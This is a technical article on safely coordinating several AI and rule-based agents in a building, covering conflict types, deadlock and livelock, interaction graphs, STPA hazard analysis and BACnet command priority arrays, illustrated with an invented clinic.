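# Coordinating several AI agents safely in one building: protocols, failures, deadlock and verification

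## What agents share in a building, and how coordination fails

A building management system is the network of controllers, sensors and software that runs a building's equipment. NIST, the US standards institute, lists heating, ventilation and air conditioning, lighting, access control, fire alarms and energy management among its functions. Chen, Malkawi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Asynchronous multi-agent reinforcement learning for coordinated control of natural ventilation* that most of these systems still run on isolated, fixed rules.

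Researchers and vendors are now adding agents to these networks. An agent is software that senses, decides and issues commands towards its own goal. It may follow fixed rules, a policy learned from data or the output of a language model. Several agents in one building act on the same rooms, cables and corridors. Even if each agent passes every test when run alone, together they can lock people in, overload the electrical supply or bring each other to a standstill.

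### From sensor to valve

The WBDG, an online guide for building designers, divides a control network into three levels. Field controllers run individual pieces of equipment by reading sensors and driving actuators such as valves, dampers, locks and motors. Building-level controllers manage functions that involve many devices. The operators' workstation is at the top level, and staff can use it to query and command any controller on the network. Some of the hardware may be outside the building, since ISO's *Building automation and control systems (BACS)* (2025) covers cloud servers as well as sensors and operator panels.

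*From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail the HVAC plant of a four-storey teaching building in Burnaby, Canada, which has ten air-handling units. One unit supplies six classrooms and an office area on the fourth floor. Supply and return fans move the air, three dampers set how much is exhausted, brought in from outside and recirculated, and an electronic valve regulates the hot water that warms it. Each control loop has a setpoint, the value it should hold, such as a supply-air temperature. The controller compares the sensor's reading with the setpoint and moves the valve, commonly by a PID rule, which combines the present error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change.

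An agent can enter this chain at several points. Much of the research concerns reinforcement learning, in which software learns a policy by trial and reward. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues find learned controllers that retune an existing loop, replace it, work alongside a model-based optimiser, or leave the loop alone and choose its setpoints and schedules. These designs use the same plant but differ in how much conventional control remains between the agent and the valve.

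Choosing setpoints is the most cautious of these arrangements, but it can still cause trouble. At every step in *ThermoLLM* (2026), a language model picks a heating and a cooling setpoint for each of five zones in a simulated office. A setpoint of 21 °C does not indicate whether the electrical supply can bear the resulting load. The two setpoints for one room can also conflict. The simulation in *One Agent per Zone* (2026) restricts setpoints to permitted ranges, but those ranges do not ensure the required gap between the heating and cooling values, so the study counts violations of that gap for every controller.

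Agents also issue kinds of command that a thermostat never did. A scheduling agent decides when the fans start or when a battery charges. Agents acting for different parties may negotiate. One acting for the grid operator may offer payment for a cut in demand, and one acting for the tenants may accept or refuse warmer rooms in the afternoon. In *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, Ghoroghi (2026) proposes one set of rules for buildings where such agents come from different vendors. Agents can also dispatch robots, and a delivery robot needs doors and lifts that other software controls.

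Language models add planning across these functions. In *OptAgent* (Jiang, Xu and Dong, 2026), a coordinating agent breaks a request into steps and assigns them to 11 specialist agents, which together can call 72 software tools. The agents run against a simulated building. Such agents are too slow for the fastest control loops. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (Neubauer, Hong and colleagues, 2026) cites a chiller controller that needs about two seconds per decision, which is fast enough to switch chillers every few minutes but too slow for a loop that must react within a second.

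### An invented clinic

The four-storey clinic in this example and all its numbers are invented. The pharmacy and the robots' charging points are on the ground floor. The top floor has an isolation room for patients with airborne infections. Its air pressure must stay below the corridor's so that air flows in, not out, when the door opens.

| Part | How it decides | What it commands | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
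| Ventilation agent | Learned policy | Fans, dampers, temperature setpoints | Fresh air, comfort, low pressure in the isolation room |
| Energy agent | Fixed rules and a forecast | Hot-water heater, battery charger, a cap on fan power | Demand below 200 kW, a low bill |
| Door-access agent | Fixed rules | Locks and door motors | Only authorised people and robots get through |
| Fleet agent | Language model | Two delivery robots, calls to the goods lift | Medicine, linen and waste reach their destinations |
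| Goods lift | Its own conventional controller | Lift car and lift doors | Carries one robot at a time |
| Fire alarm panel | Conventional wired logic, no AI | On alarm: frees escape doors, stops fans, sends the lift to the ground floor | Evacuation and smoke control |

A joint action is the set of commands that all the clinic's agents have in force at a given moment. A conflict occurs when those commands, or their physical effects, counteract each other or create a hazard. The definition includes physical effects because agents can conflict without controlling the same equipment.

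### Device, variable, capacity, space

Shared devices are the easiest case to see. The ventilation agent sets the speed of the main fan and the energy agent caps it, so both write to the same point on the network. Building engineers faced this problem long before AI. The OPC Foundation, an industry body for data-exchange standards, gives the example of a schedule, a facility manager and a service technician all commanding one object under BACnet, a widely used building protocol. BACnet settles such cases by ranking the commands. An engineer can find shared devices by listing who has write access to each device.

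A list of shared devices does not reveal shared physical variables. The door-access agent and the ventilation agent have no device in common, but if the door-access agent holds the isolation room open for a slow robot, the pressure difference disappears, whatever the fans do. Temperature links rooms in the same way. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Physics-Informed Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Building Energy System Control*, reviewed 34 studies of multi-agent learning in building energy systems and found 12 in which each agent learned to value its actions using only its own local readings. They warn that under this design one zone can heat while its neighbour cools; both agents would be doing what their training rewarded.

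Limited capacity adds up across agents. In the office that *One Agent per Zone* simulates, the five zones on each floor have separate dampers, heaters and thermostats, and all five draw on one fan, one two-speed cooling coil and one outdoor-air system. The clinic's electrical supply works the same way. Let *b* be the load that no agent controls and *p₁* to *pₙ* the loads that the agents add. The requirement is

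*b + p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ ≤ 200 kW*

at every moment, and no agent can check it from its own *p* alone. A cap on each agent guarantees the total only if the caps, together with the highest possible *b*, fit under the limit, and that usually leaves power unused. Capacity also couples rooms that are far apart. Wang and colleagues let each agent learn mainly from adjacent zones, and they concede that this may fail where a central chiller or heat store links distant ones.

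Agents share the goods lift, a narrow corridor and the landing in front of a door. Software can revoke a command in a millisecond, but a robot in a lift car stays there until something moves it. A lease, which is permission to use a device or space until a set time, can therefore expire while the robot is still in the lift. The fleet agent's records may then show the car as empty when it is occupied.

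### Two kinds of requirement

A safety property is a requirement that something bad never happens, such as demand exceeding 200 kW or the lift moving with its doors open. A progress property, which computer scientists call a liveness property, is a requirement that something needed eventually happens, such as every medicine order reaching its ward or every room that needs fresh air getting it.

Safety and liveness requirements differ in the evidence needed to show a violation. A single reading of 201 kW proves that the safety requirement was broken, but no log, however long, can disprove that an order will eventually arrive, because it might arrive after the log ends. Patients also need their orders on time, so in practice an engineer adds a deadline, say 20 minutes for an urgent medicine, and the system can record a missed deadline with a time stamp. The deadline formally turns the requirement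 into a safety property, which is much easier to monitor, but somebody has to decide how long each kind of request may wait.

### Five failures

A race occurs when the result depends on the order or timing of the agents' actions. Suppose the clinic draws 150 kW at ten o'clock. The ventilation agent reads the meter, finds 50 kW free and adds 30 kW of cooling. In the same second, the energy agent reads the same 150 kW and switches on the hot-water heater, which takes 35 kW. Either command alone would stay under the 200 kW limit, but together they bring the load to 215 kW. If either agent had read the meter a few seconds later, it would have held back, so a system with a race can pass a hundred tests before the fault appears.

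Deadlock is a state in which each member of a group waits for another member, so none can proceed. One robot stands in the goods lift on the top floor and needs the landing to get out. The other stands on the landing and needs the lift. Neither has made a mistake by its own rules, and waiting longer will not help. (Such a circle of waiting is one of four conditions that must hold together for a deadlock of this sort.)

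In a livelock, the agents keep acting or yielding, but none makes progress. For example, two robots meet in a corridor too narrow for both. Each backs off to let the other pass, each finds the way clear, and both drive forward again. A monitor that looks for idle machines will miss this, because both robots keep moving and adding manoeuvres to the log.

Starvation means that one agent or job waits indefinitely while others get service. If the fleet agent always gives the lift to medicine before waste, and medicine orders keep coming, the waste stays on the top floor. The lift is busy all day and the average delivery time may look excellent, so the problem is visible only in the age of the oldest waiting job.

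Oscillation is a repeated swing of a command or a physical value, typically because a controller reacts to another controller or to the delayed result of its own last action. For example, the energy agent slows the fans to save power, carbon dioxide builds up, the ventilation agent speeds the fans up, power demand rises, and the energy agent slows them again. A single badly set rule can also cause oscillation. Wang and colleagues found a case in the records of a commercial building in Boston. Its conventional control system chose between heating and cooling by outdoor temperature, with thresholds only 0.5 °C apart, while outdoor sensors are typically accurate to about ±1 °C. Sensor noise alone was enough to switch the mode, and after midday the system alternated between heating and cooling, wasting energy all afternoon.

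Deadlock, livelock and starvation prevent agents from making progress. A race more often breaks a safety property, as the overload does, though an unlucky order of messages can also start a deadlock. Oscillation breaks a safety property if it crosses a hard limit, and is a failure of progress if it only wears out a damper and keeps a room from settling.

### Why stopping everything is not enough

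A system can satisfy many safety properties by doing nothing. Suppose all the clinic's equipment sits behind a pre-dispatch check, an independent test of a proposed joint action before any command reaches an actuator, and the check refuses every command. No robot will strike anyone, no agent will push demand over the limit, and no door will open for a stranger. A verification tool that examined only those three properties would pass the design, even though the antibiotic would stay in the pharmacy and a full waiting room would get no fresh air.

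Stopping can also be unsafe. If the fans stop, the isolation room loses its low pressure, which directly violates a safety property. Engineers therefore define a safe state, the condition equipment should take when control fails, separately for each device and hazard. For example, an escape door should fail unlocked, a medicine store should fail locked, and the goods lift should finish at a landing with its doors open.

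Measures that reduce waiting can also make a system less safe. An engineer who has seen robots wait for an hour may add a rule that grants the lift to the next robot after ten minutes, whether or not the lift is free. The rule gets robots moving again, but it can eventually send one into an occupied car. Most measures against waiting either take something away from its current user or let an agent skip a check, so each needs its own safety argument.

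Learned agents blur the distinction because training can turn a requirement into a penalty to be weighed against other goals. Wang and colleagues put the temperature limits into the reward as penalties, which the agents could trade against energy. In 114 simulated days, the mean cumulative violation fell from 7.57 °C under the building's existing control to 1.60 °C. This is a large improvement in comfort, but violations still occurred. For the isolation room's pressure or the 200 kW limit, a penalty in training can't replace a hard limit enforced outside the policy.

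### What runs in real buildings in 2026

A small number of real buildings have used learned controllers. Wang and colleagues reviewed 34 multi-agent studies, 33 of which had used only simulation, and then ran their own agents for 42 winter days in 18 zones of a commercial building in Syracuse. Chen and colleagues coordinated two agents in a real office. One controlled a fast-acting automated window, and the other controlled the slow-acting valve of a cooled floor and guided the window agent. Comfort and air quality were good for more than 90% of occupied hours, and mechanical cooling ran for 21% fewer hours than under conventional rules. The agents did coordinate, but this was a fairly easy case because one team designed both and gave them the same reward.

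Field trials of single controllers give an idea of how uncertain even the energy figures are. *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) tested two controllers in a house. Relative to a constant setpoint, the reinforcement learning controller saved 20.9% of heat-pump energy (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 38.3%), and the model predictive controller saved 18.1% (4.4 to 30.9%). Both probably saved energy, but the trial doesn't show which saved more. None of these field trials connected the heating or cooling to doors, lifts or robots, the combination that makes the clinic difficult.

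Language-model agents are less mature. Neubauer and colleagues coded 66 peer-reviewed studies of language models in heating, ventilation and air conditioning, published between 2023 and March 2026. Four reached the pilot stage, and none reported sustained operation. Of the 15 studies on control, 12 used only simulation. The strongest field evidence comes from one office, where a language model chose setpoints with people in the loop over two periods totalling about seven and a half weeks. That study reported energy savings of 47.9%. No study gave a language model unsupervised authority over a function with direct safety consequences, such as emergency ventilation. The prototypes also lacked the layers that such authority would require: wrappers that enforce limits, fixed fallback controllers and independent sensor watchdogs. Because peer review is slow, this count will miss the newest systems,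 but better models would not remove the need for independent watchdogs.

Vendors describe much more advanced deployments. The start-up Noda reports a portfolio of 1,200 buildings and a platform that finds and fixes problems without human intervention, though the performance figures are the company's own (Russo, 2026, *Noda Launches Agentic AI for Commercial Building Operations*). R-Zero (2026) announced in July that its software had been installed in a children's hospital at Stanford. The software adjusts setpoints automatically, but the announcement quotes only R-Zero's chief executive, and its claim of 20 to 40% less energy describes the product in general, not measurements at the hospital. In October Honeywell introduced agents meant to coordinate actions across a site's existing systems, with a pilot at an Nvidia campus, according to Climate Control News' *AI platform for facility operations*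 (2026). These announcements are decent evidence that engineers will soon have to connect such products, but not that the products work safely together. To judge that, an engineer should ask for the operator's own logs, including the conflicts, refused commands and stalls.

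## Finding harmful interactions before agents are connected

An engineer can find many conflicts on paper before any agent runs, rather than afterwards in the logs, by working out what each agent can command and how each command affects the building. This requires access lists, wiring diagrams, floor plans and some measurements.

### Drawing the interaction graph

An interaction graph is a diagram in which arrows join agents, actuators, physical variables, sensors and hazards. Each arrow means that one item can command, change or trigger the next. The engineer builds and uses the graph in four steps:

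1. List every actuator that each agent can command. The access rights in the building management system are a better source than the product brochure, because an agent may hold rights that its vendor never expected it to use.
2. List the physical effects of each command, including the unwanted ones. Opening a door lets air and heat through, and the moving door may trip a motion sensor. Switching off a circuit stops everything that draws power from it.
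3. Join the lists. Draw an arrow from each effect to every sensor that can pick it up, and from each sensor to every agent that acts on its readings.
4. Write down the hazards and search for paths that end in one.

Searching backwards from the hazards usually saves time, since there are fewer hazards than commands. For example, the low pressure in the clinic's isolation room depends on the fans, the dampers and the position of the door. The ventilation agent, the energy agent and the fire panel can each slow or stop the fans. The door-access agent opens the door when a robot requests entry, and the fleet agent sends the robots. A language model that schedules linen deliveries can therefore contribute to an infection hazard, even though it can't command a fan or a lock.

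A path shows only that an interaction is possible. The engineer still has to check whether the effect is strong enough to matter and whether all the conditions along the path can hold at once. Some paths are intentional, like the one from a smoke detector to the lock of an escape door.

### Three classes of conflict

*SHACR* (Marghalani, Aljoby and Arslan, 2026) sorts the conflicts in such a graph into three classes. The SHACR prototype looks for conflicts among smart-home automations. Each automation is a rule with a trigger, a condition and an action, for example "when the hall sensor detects motion, if it is daytime, unlock the door". A set of these rules is a simple agent.

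The simplest harmful interactions are contradictory commands, such as when a cooling rule switches an air conditioner on while an energy-saving rule switches it off. Software can find this conflict by comparing the text of the two rules, because both name the same device. Designers must separately decide which command takes priority.

In another class, rules interact through a shared variable, such as room temperature. One rule controls a heater and a second controls a motorised window, and neither refers to the other's device. The heater warms the room until the second rule opens the window, which cools the room and makes the heater start again.

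Rules can also interfere through wiring or layout. For example, an energy-saving rule may switch off a smart plug at night, while a surveillance rule on another platform switches on a security camera when the residents are away. If the camera draws its power from that plug, it will not run at night even when the home is empty. Marghalani and colleagues call the three classes logical, semantic and physical, but the terminology varies. In *A Survey on Conflict Detection in IoT-based Smart Homes*, Huang, Chaki and colleagues (2023) found much the same problems described as feature interactions, interference threats and inter-rule vulnerabilities, which are useful terms for searching the literature.

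The main example in *SHACR* belongs to the wiring-and-layout class and involves three rules. The first starts a robot vacuum on a schedule. The second sets a "presence" flag when the motion sensor at the entrance detects movement. The third unlocks the front door when the flag is set in the daytime. When the vacuum crosses the entrance hall, it trips the sensor, the flag changes, and the door unlocks with nobody at home. The text of the rules doesn't mention that a moving vacuum trips the sensor. Adding an arrow to the graph from the vacuum's "run" command to the sensor's "motion detected" state completes the path to the lock.

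The engineer can break this path at any arrow, but each break has a drawback. If the presence rule ignores motion while the vacuum runs, a resident who comes home during cleaning has to use a key. Any burglar alarm that relies on the same flag also stops working during that time. A safer fix would be for the unlock rule to require a second sign of a person, such as a recognised phone.

### Where the arrows come from

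The method comes mainly from two sources, the analysis of app code and physical measurement. *Cross-App Interference Threats in Smart Homes* (Chi, Zeng and colleagues, 2018) describes HomeGuard, which extracts rules from the source code of apps for Samsung's SmartThings platform. It uses symbolic execution, which follows every branch of a program with placeholders instead of sensor values and records the conditions under which each command can occur. A constraint solver then tests whether the conditions of two rules can hold at the same time. HomeGuard also has a table of physical effects, which lists whether each command raises, lowers or does not change a quantity such as temperature, light, humidity or noise.

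HomeGuard checks each pair of rules for seven patterns:

| What the first rule affects | Patterns |
|---|---|
| The second rule's action | Opposite commands to one device; opposite effects on one variable through different devices |
| The second rule's trigger | The first sets off the second; the second then cancels the first; the two set each other off in a loop |
| The second rule's condition | The first makes the condition true; the first makes it false |

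A false condition is easy to overlook because nothing visible happens. In one example, a night-time rule switches off a floor lamp, so a burglar-detection rule that checks the lamp can miss a break-in.

HomeGuard extracted the rules correctly from 124 of 146 public apps. Chi and colleagues then compared the 90 apps that control devices, pair by pair, and found many interferences. In one chain of three apps, the first switched on power outlets when it detected motion, the second changed the home's mode when a switch changed, and the third restored the lock settings saved for that mode. Together they could unlock a door whenever something moved. In one pair, running the air conditioner could push the home's power use over the limit at which an energy-saving app switched the air conditioner off. The clinic's ventilation and energy agents might interfere in a similar way.

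These results describe a catalogue of apps, not conflicts in people's homes. The test treated two apps as sharing a device whenever they used the same type of device. HomeGuard also reports every interference and leaves the homeowner to judge which ones are unwanted.

A table of rises and falls doesn't show whether an effect is strong enough to matter. An oven warms a kitchen, but perhaps not enough to trigger the rule that opens the window. In *Discovering IoT Physical Channel Vulnerabilities*, Ozmen, Celik and colleagues (2022) measured the effects in a real house with 14 actuators, six sensors and 39 apps. Their software, IoTSeer, starts with a model in which every command affects every channel (temperature, humidity, light, sound, motion and smoke). The team ran each actuator alone while the sensors recorded for 30 minutes. IoTSeer then removed every effect it could not distinguish from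 background noise. This order is sound because an effect nobody thought of stays in the model until a measurement rules it out.

IoTSeer also adds together the effects of different devices. The air conditioner, washing machine and dryer were each too quiet to trip the sound sensor in its original position, but together they tripped it and set off three apps. Checking devices one pair at a time would miss this. To find such cases, IoTSeer simulates the house, varies when apps switch devices on, and searches for a run that breaks a safety rule. It can't use exhaustive model checking because times and temperatures vary continuously.

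The search found 16 violations, and the team reproduced all of them in the house. In one group, a robot vacuum tripped the motion sensor and set off five apps, one of which unlocked the patio door. The team judged that three earlier tools would each have found at most two of the 16, and that one would also have raised 18 false alarms.

Reproducing the violations confirms that the alarms were real, but it doesn't show how many conflicts IoTSeer missed. The graph also goes out of date. When the team moved the television and the light and sound sensors, three of the physical channels behind the earlier violations disappeared and two new ones appeared. The measurements took about seven hours for 14 actuators, so a building with 1,000 actuators would need about 500 hours at the same rate. Some commands, such as stopping the fans of an occupied isolation room, are too dangerous to try. The engineer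 has to rely on calculation for those, or keep the arrow in the graph.

### Searching the graph with a language model

An early version of SHACR searched its graph with a fixed database query, which could find only contradictory commands. In the final version, software retrieves the part of the graph that describes one apartment, and a language model decides which rules conflict. Marghalani and colleagues call the method deterministic graph traversal, but that term describes the retrieval better than the model's decisions, which can vary.

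They tested it on 203 rules in 70 apartments of a simulated building. Of these rules, 88 took part in a conflict and 115 did not. Precision is the share of flagged rules that really are in conflict, and recall is the share of conflicting rules that the system flags. The F1 score combines them:

*F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)*

A perfect score is 1, and a low value of either precision or recall pulls the score down.

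| Set-up | Precision | Recall | F1 | Conflicting rules missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with rule text only | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 46 | 14 |
| Same model with the graph | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 18 | 20 |
| Same model with the graph and seven worked examples in the prompt | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 9 | 0 |

The gain from 0.59 to 0.79 is good evidence that the graph helps, because the model, Claude Sonnet 4 (released in May 2025), stayed the same. A newer model may reason better, but no model can work out from rule text alone which plug powers the camera. With the seven examples but no graph, F1 reached only 0.66.

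The score of 0.95 is less trustworthy because the test was no longer independent. Four of the seven examples targeted the kinds of false alarm that the system had raised on these same rules. Marghalani and colleagues say that the perfect precision is probably optimistic for real homes.

The system was also worse than its average at finding conflicts through a shared variable, which matter a great deal in larger buildings. With the graph but no worked examples, it found only 52% of these conflicts, compared with 89% of contradictory commands and 77% of conflicts through wiring or layout. Heating, cooling and ventilation interact mostly through shared variables, and an engineer who relied on this search alone could miss about half of the shared-variable conflicts.

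The testbed cannot show how the method would perform in a working building. It had about three rules per apartment and no physical equipment to confirm that a predicted conflict would occur. Software inferred the physical effects from device documentation and rule text, and this would be harder in an old building whose drawings no longer match its wiring. Homes also have fewer devices than larger settings, and residents arrange those devices around individual preferences, as Huang and colleagues point out.

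Conflicts were common in the testbed too, where 43% of the rules were involved in one. If only 5% of 1,000 rules were involved in conflicts, then at the error rates measured without worked examples, the system would flag 40 of the 50 conflicting rules and about 165 of the 950 harmless ones, so about four in five alarms would be false.

SHACR also suggests repairs, and a person must approve each one before the software changes the graph. After the change, the software automatically checks only for contradictory commands on a shared device. This check could not confirm that a repair had closed the vacuum's path to the front door, so an engineer would have to repeat the full search.

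### Asking how each command could cause harm

A graph contains only the dependencies that somebody included, and its arrows show little about timing. Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from the commands instead. Leveson and Thomas (2018) designed it for accidents in which every component may work as intended. Their *STPA Handbook* describes rental cars in Washington state with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while its engine was off. The device disabled these cars whenever they travelled by ferry, and the ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived. Checking only for broken parts would not have revealed this problem, because the cars had none.

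STPA has four steps. The analyst defines the losses and hazards, diagrams who controls what and what feedback they get, identifies unsafe control actions, and works out how each could happen. An unsafe control action is a command, or a missing command, that leads to a hazard in a particular context and under worst-case conditions. A controller can fail to give a needed command, give one when it shouldn't, give it at the wrong time, or keep it in force for too long or too short a time.

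For the clinic's escape doors, the analysis might begin like this:

| Command | Not given | Wrongly given | Wrong time | Wrong duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door-access agent locks an escape door | A stranger walks in at night | People cannot leave during a fire | The lock closes before the last patient has left | The lock stays on into an evacuation |
| Fire panel frees the escape doors | People cannot leave during a fire | An intruder gets in although there is no fire | Smoke reaches the exit before the door opens | The doors lock again when someone silences the alarm, with people still inside |

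The engineer turns each cell into a requirement. For example, the "wrongly given" cell in the first row becomes "The door-access agent must not lock an escape door while a fire alarm is active." *A comprehensive safety engineering approach for software-intensive systems based on STPA* (2016) adds a systematic way to find the relevant contexts. The analyst lists the variables that determine whether a command is safe and goes through their combinations. For the lock command, these variables might be whether an alarm is active, whether the clinic is open and whether anyone is still inside, which gives eight combinations.

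The agent's information about those variables can be wrong. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) calls this information a process model, the controller's internal representation of the things it interacts with. If the data link from the fire panel fails, the door-access agent may keep using the last value it received, "no alarm", and lock the door as its rules require. The requirement must therefore also cover a lost link.

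A correct command may also fail to take effect, which is a separate kind of scenario in STPA. Leveson and Thomas give the example of aircraft batteries that malfunctioned in 2013. A control system was supposed to open valves and clear the smoke, but the battery fault also shut down the unit that powered the system. In the clinic, the engineer should check whether any single electrical fault could both start a fire and disable the equipment that responds to it.

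### From single commands to combinations

Two commands can each pass this analysis and still be dangerous together. Stopping the fans is acceptable while the isolation room's door stays shut, and opening the door briefly for a robot is acceptable while the fans run. But once the fire panel has stopped the fans, the closed door is the main barrier to infectious air, and opening it can let that air reach a corridor that people are using to escape. The door-access agent should therefore refuse robots at that door during an alarm, but it must still let staff bring the patient out.

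Researchers have extended STPA to find such cases. *Application of STPA to the integration of multiple control systems* uses the unsafe control actions already identified for separate systems to help the analyst find possible conflicts between their controllers. This method suits a building whose agents come from different vendors. Kopeikin's *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers* (2024) goes further with STPA-Teaming, which examines combinations of commands and looks for gaps, overlaps, transfers and mismatches in authority.

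All four problems could affect the clinic's escape doors. A gap occurs if the panel and the door-access agent each leave relocking to the other after a fire drill, so the doors stay unlocked all night. An overlap occurs if the agent's automatic relock timer runs while the panel is holding the doors free. Control can also return to the agent too early, while people are still inside. Finally, if the panel treats the alarm as active while the agent treats it as over, the two have inconsistent information about which one has authority.

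The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of commands. If each of 20 commands is either in force or not, there are 2²⁰, or more than a million, joint actions to analyse, even before considering timing. Kopeikin's method keeps the work manageable by grouping cases at a more abstract level. In a case study of crewed and uncrewed aircraft working together, it found causes of unsafe behaviour that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had missed. This is encouraging, but one aircraft study doesn't show how much effort the method would take in a building or how many conflicts it would miss.

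### Agents without rules to read

HomeGuard can only analyze apps whose source code contains their automation rules. Chi and colleagues left 36 web-service apps out of their test because outside programs supplied the automation. Learned agents pose a similar problem, since a learned policy is a large set of numbers, and a language model's commands depend on its prompt, its tools and whatever text reaches it. Even if engineers observe such an agent for weeks without seeing it issue a particular command, they can't conclude that it never will.

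The interaction analysis therefore has to cover everything the agent's permissions allow. In the graph, the engineer draws an arrow from the agent to every actuator it can command and assumes that it may use any of them at any time, in any order. IoTSeer starts from a similarly broad assumption about physical effects, but measurement can then rule out many of them. A heater that is too weak to trigger the rule that opens a window will remain too weak until someone changes the heater, the rule or the layout. A policy's past behavior doesn't give the same assurance about which actuators the agent will use later.

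STPA works better when rules are missing because the analyst asks about commands and contexts. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) applies the same four categories to a system with a neural-network controller, and *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) uses STPA to study how people could lose control of AI systems. The last step is harder with a learned agent because the analyst can seldom say precisely why the agent would issue an unsafe command, and so has to assume that it might.

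This assumption produces many false alarms. Suppose the clinic has 40 powered doors and deliveries need only six of them. With a rule-based scheduler that names those six, the engineer needs to examine only those. If the language-model fleet agent has permission to request any door, the engineer must also examine the other 34, including the one to the medicine store. Most of the paths through them will never occur in practice, but the engineer still has to assess each one.

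Removing a permission is usually better than arguing that the agent is unlikely to use it. If the door-access agent rejects robot requests for the other 34 doors, those requests can no longer cause harm, and the engineer can delete their arrows from the graph. Limiting values and rates also helps. An agent that can set temperatures only between 19 and 24 °C, and only once every 15 minutes, has far fewer ways to disturb other equipment. These limits must be enforced outside the agent, because a language model may fail to follow an instruction in its prompt.

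Narrow permissions reduce conflicts but do not eliminate them. Chi and colleagues found that apps could interfere even when each had only the permissions it needed. A fleet agent without permission to open a door can still open one by sending a robot past a motion sensor. The engineer should therefore record the actuators an agent can reach indirectly through the graph as well as those it can command directly.

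An analysis of a particular policy goes out of date whenever the vendor retrains the agent or replaces its language model, but the broad analysis of permissions remains valid as long as the permissions, the equipment, the layout and the other agents' rules stay the same.

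## Deciding whose command a device obeys

Some devices, such as the clinic's main fan, still take commands from several agents even after an engineer removes every unnecessary permission. The BACnet protocol ranks these commands with a priority array, a list of 16 slots for a single controllable point, such as the position of a damper.

### The priority array

The array works in four steps:

1. Each command carries a priority from 1 (highest) to 16 (lowest), and the device stores the commanded value in the slot with that number. A command without a priority goes into slot 16.
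2. The device obeys the value in the highest filled slot. Values in lower slots stay in the array but have no effect.
3. To withdraw a command, its sender writes NULL, an empty value, into the same slot. The next filled slot then takes over.
4. If all 16 slots are empty, the device uses a preset value called the relinquish default.

Five slots have standard names. Beckhoff's *Command prioritization*, a controller manufacturer's reference page, lists them as manual life safety (1), automatic life safety (2), critical equipment control (5), minimum on/off times (6) and manual operator (8). Sites and vendors decide how to use the rest. For example, Johnson Controls' *Command Priority Levels* (2022) assigns slot 7 to delays for heavy equipment and slot 15 to schedules.

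Suppose the array for one of the clinic's outdoor-air dampers contains these commands during a fire drill:

| Slot | Source | Commanded opening |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Smoke control | 0% |
| 8 | Operator | 100% |
| 14 | Ventilation agent | 60% |
| 16 | Energy agent | 20% |

The damper is closed because slot 2 has the highest priority of the filled slots. The operator tried to open it during the drill, saw nothing move and forgot about the command, which is still in slot 8. When smoke control writes NULL to slot 2, the operator's command takes effect and the damper opens to 100%, although both agents are commanding less. On a winter night, that much outdoor air could freeze a heating coil. The damper moves to the ventilation agent's 60% only when someone releases slot 8. If the ventilation agent also releases its slot, the damper moves to the energy agent's 20%, and if the energy agent then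 releases its slot, the damper goes to the default.

The device accepts and stores all of these commands, including the ones that have no effect. An agent that treats a successful write as proof that the damper moved will therefore misjudge the state of the building. It needs to read back the value in force and preferably check a position sensor.

### How priorities go wrong

If two agents write to the same slot, the array can't rank their commands. With both agents at slot 14, the damper follows whichever command came last, so it may swing between 60% and 20% as the agents take turns. When the energy agent writes NULL to release its command, it also deletes the ventilation agent's command. These conflicts are especially likely in slot 16, because every command without a stated priority goes there. Each agent should have its own slot, but only eight are below the manual operator. If the site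 keeps slot 16 for stray commands and slot 15 for schedules, six remain.

Some points have no priority array. According to Software Toolbox, a vendor of communication software, physical outputs always have one, but software values have one only if the manufacturer included it. Without an array, each write replaces the last. Letting a learned controller adjust only setpoints is the most cautious arrangement, but many setpoints are software values, so the controller may get no protection from an array.

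Priorities also become meaningless if every vendor chooses a high slot. On one Schneider Electric system, workstation programs write at slot 8 by default, the same slot as the manual operator. If a technician closes a damper from the workstation, the next automatic command can reopen it. Changing such defaults later is risky. Schneider Electric warns that on another of its systems, the change affects the whole installation. The building's engineer should allocate the slots before any agent connects and restrict each agent to its own. Some platforms support such restrictions. Siemens' *Command Priorities and Priority Arrays* describes user privileges that determine which priority levels a person can command.

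Forgotten overrides are a familiar problem in ordinary buildings. In *Cultivating the Next Generation of Analytics Software*, Granderson, Velmurugan and colleagues describe a field test in which an override held a chilled-water valve partly open from shortly after two in the afternoon. The supply air had been too warm even with the valve fully open, so the override made matters worse. By about nine the next morning, software had diagnosed the fault and released the valve with an operator's authorisation. Such software can check the priority array for manual commands older than a set limit. Granderson and colleagues recommend that staff make the final decision on each release, which is sensible because an old override may be protecting someone working on the equipment.

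The array does not show every override. Cx Associates (2014), an energy consultancy, found four pumps running near full speed because someone had switched their motor drives from "auto" to "hand", perhaps months earlier. While the drives were in "hand", no agent could have slowed the pumps by writing to any slot in the array.

If an agent crashes, its last command stays in its slot until something clears it. Granderson and colleagues recommend that the outside software send the building management system a regular signal, called a heartbeat. When the signal stops, the building returns to its own control sequences. A lease serves a similar purpose for shared devices because the permission expires on its own. Restarting a device to clear a stale command is a poor substitute because it can empty every slot, including those with commands that should remain.

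To trace these faults, staff need to know who filled each slot and when. ASHRAE (2020), the engineering society that maintains BACnet, specifies a property that records the time of the latest command at each priority, and Elipse Software's *timeValue.valueSourceArray* documents another that records the command's source. *Innovating the next generation of commercial smart building software* (Casillas, Granderson and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of outside software at a courthouse in Washington, DC, where staff asked what priority the software's commands had and whether the system logged them.

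### A fan and a damper can both obey and still break a duct

Even a well-managed priority array resolves competing commands for only one device. Suppose smoke control closes the clinic's main supply damper at slot 2 but sends no command to the fan. The fan's highest-priority filled slot then holds the ventilation agent's command to run at 90% speed. Each device follows the correct command, but the fan pushes air against a closed damper until the duct splits.

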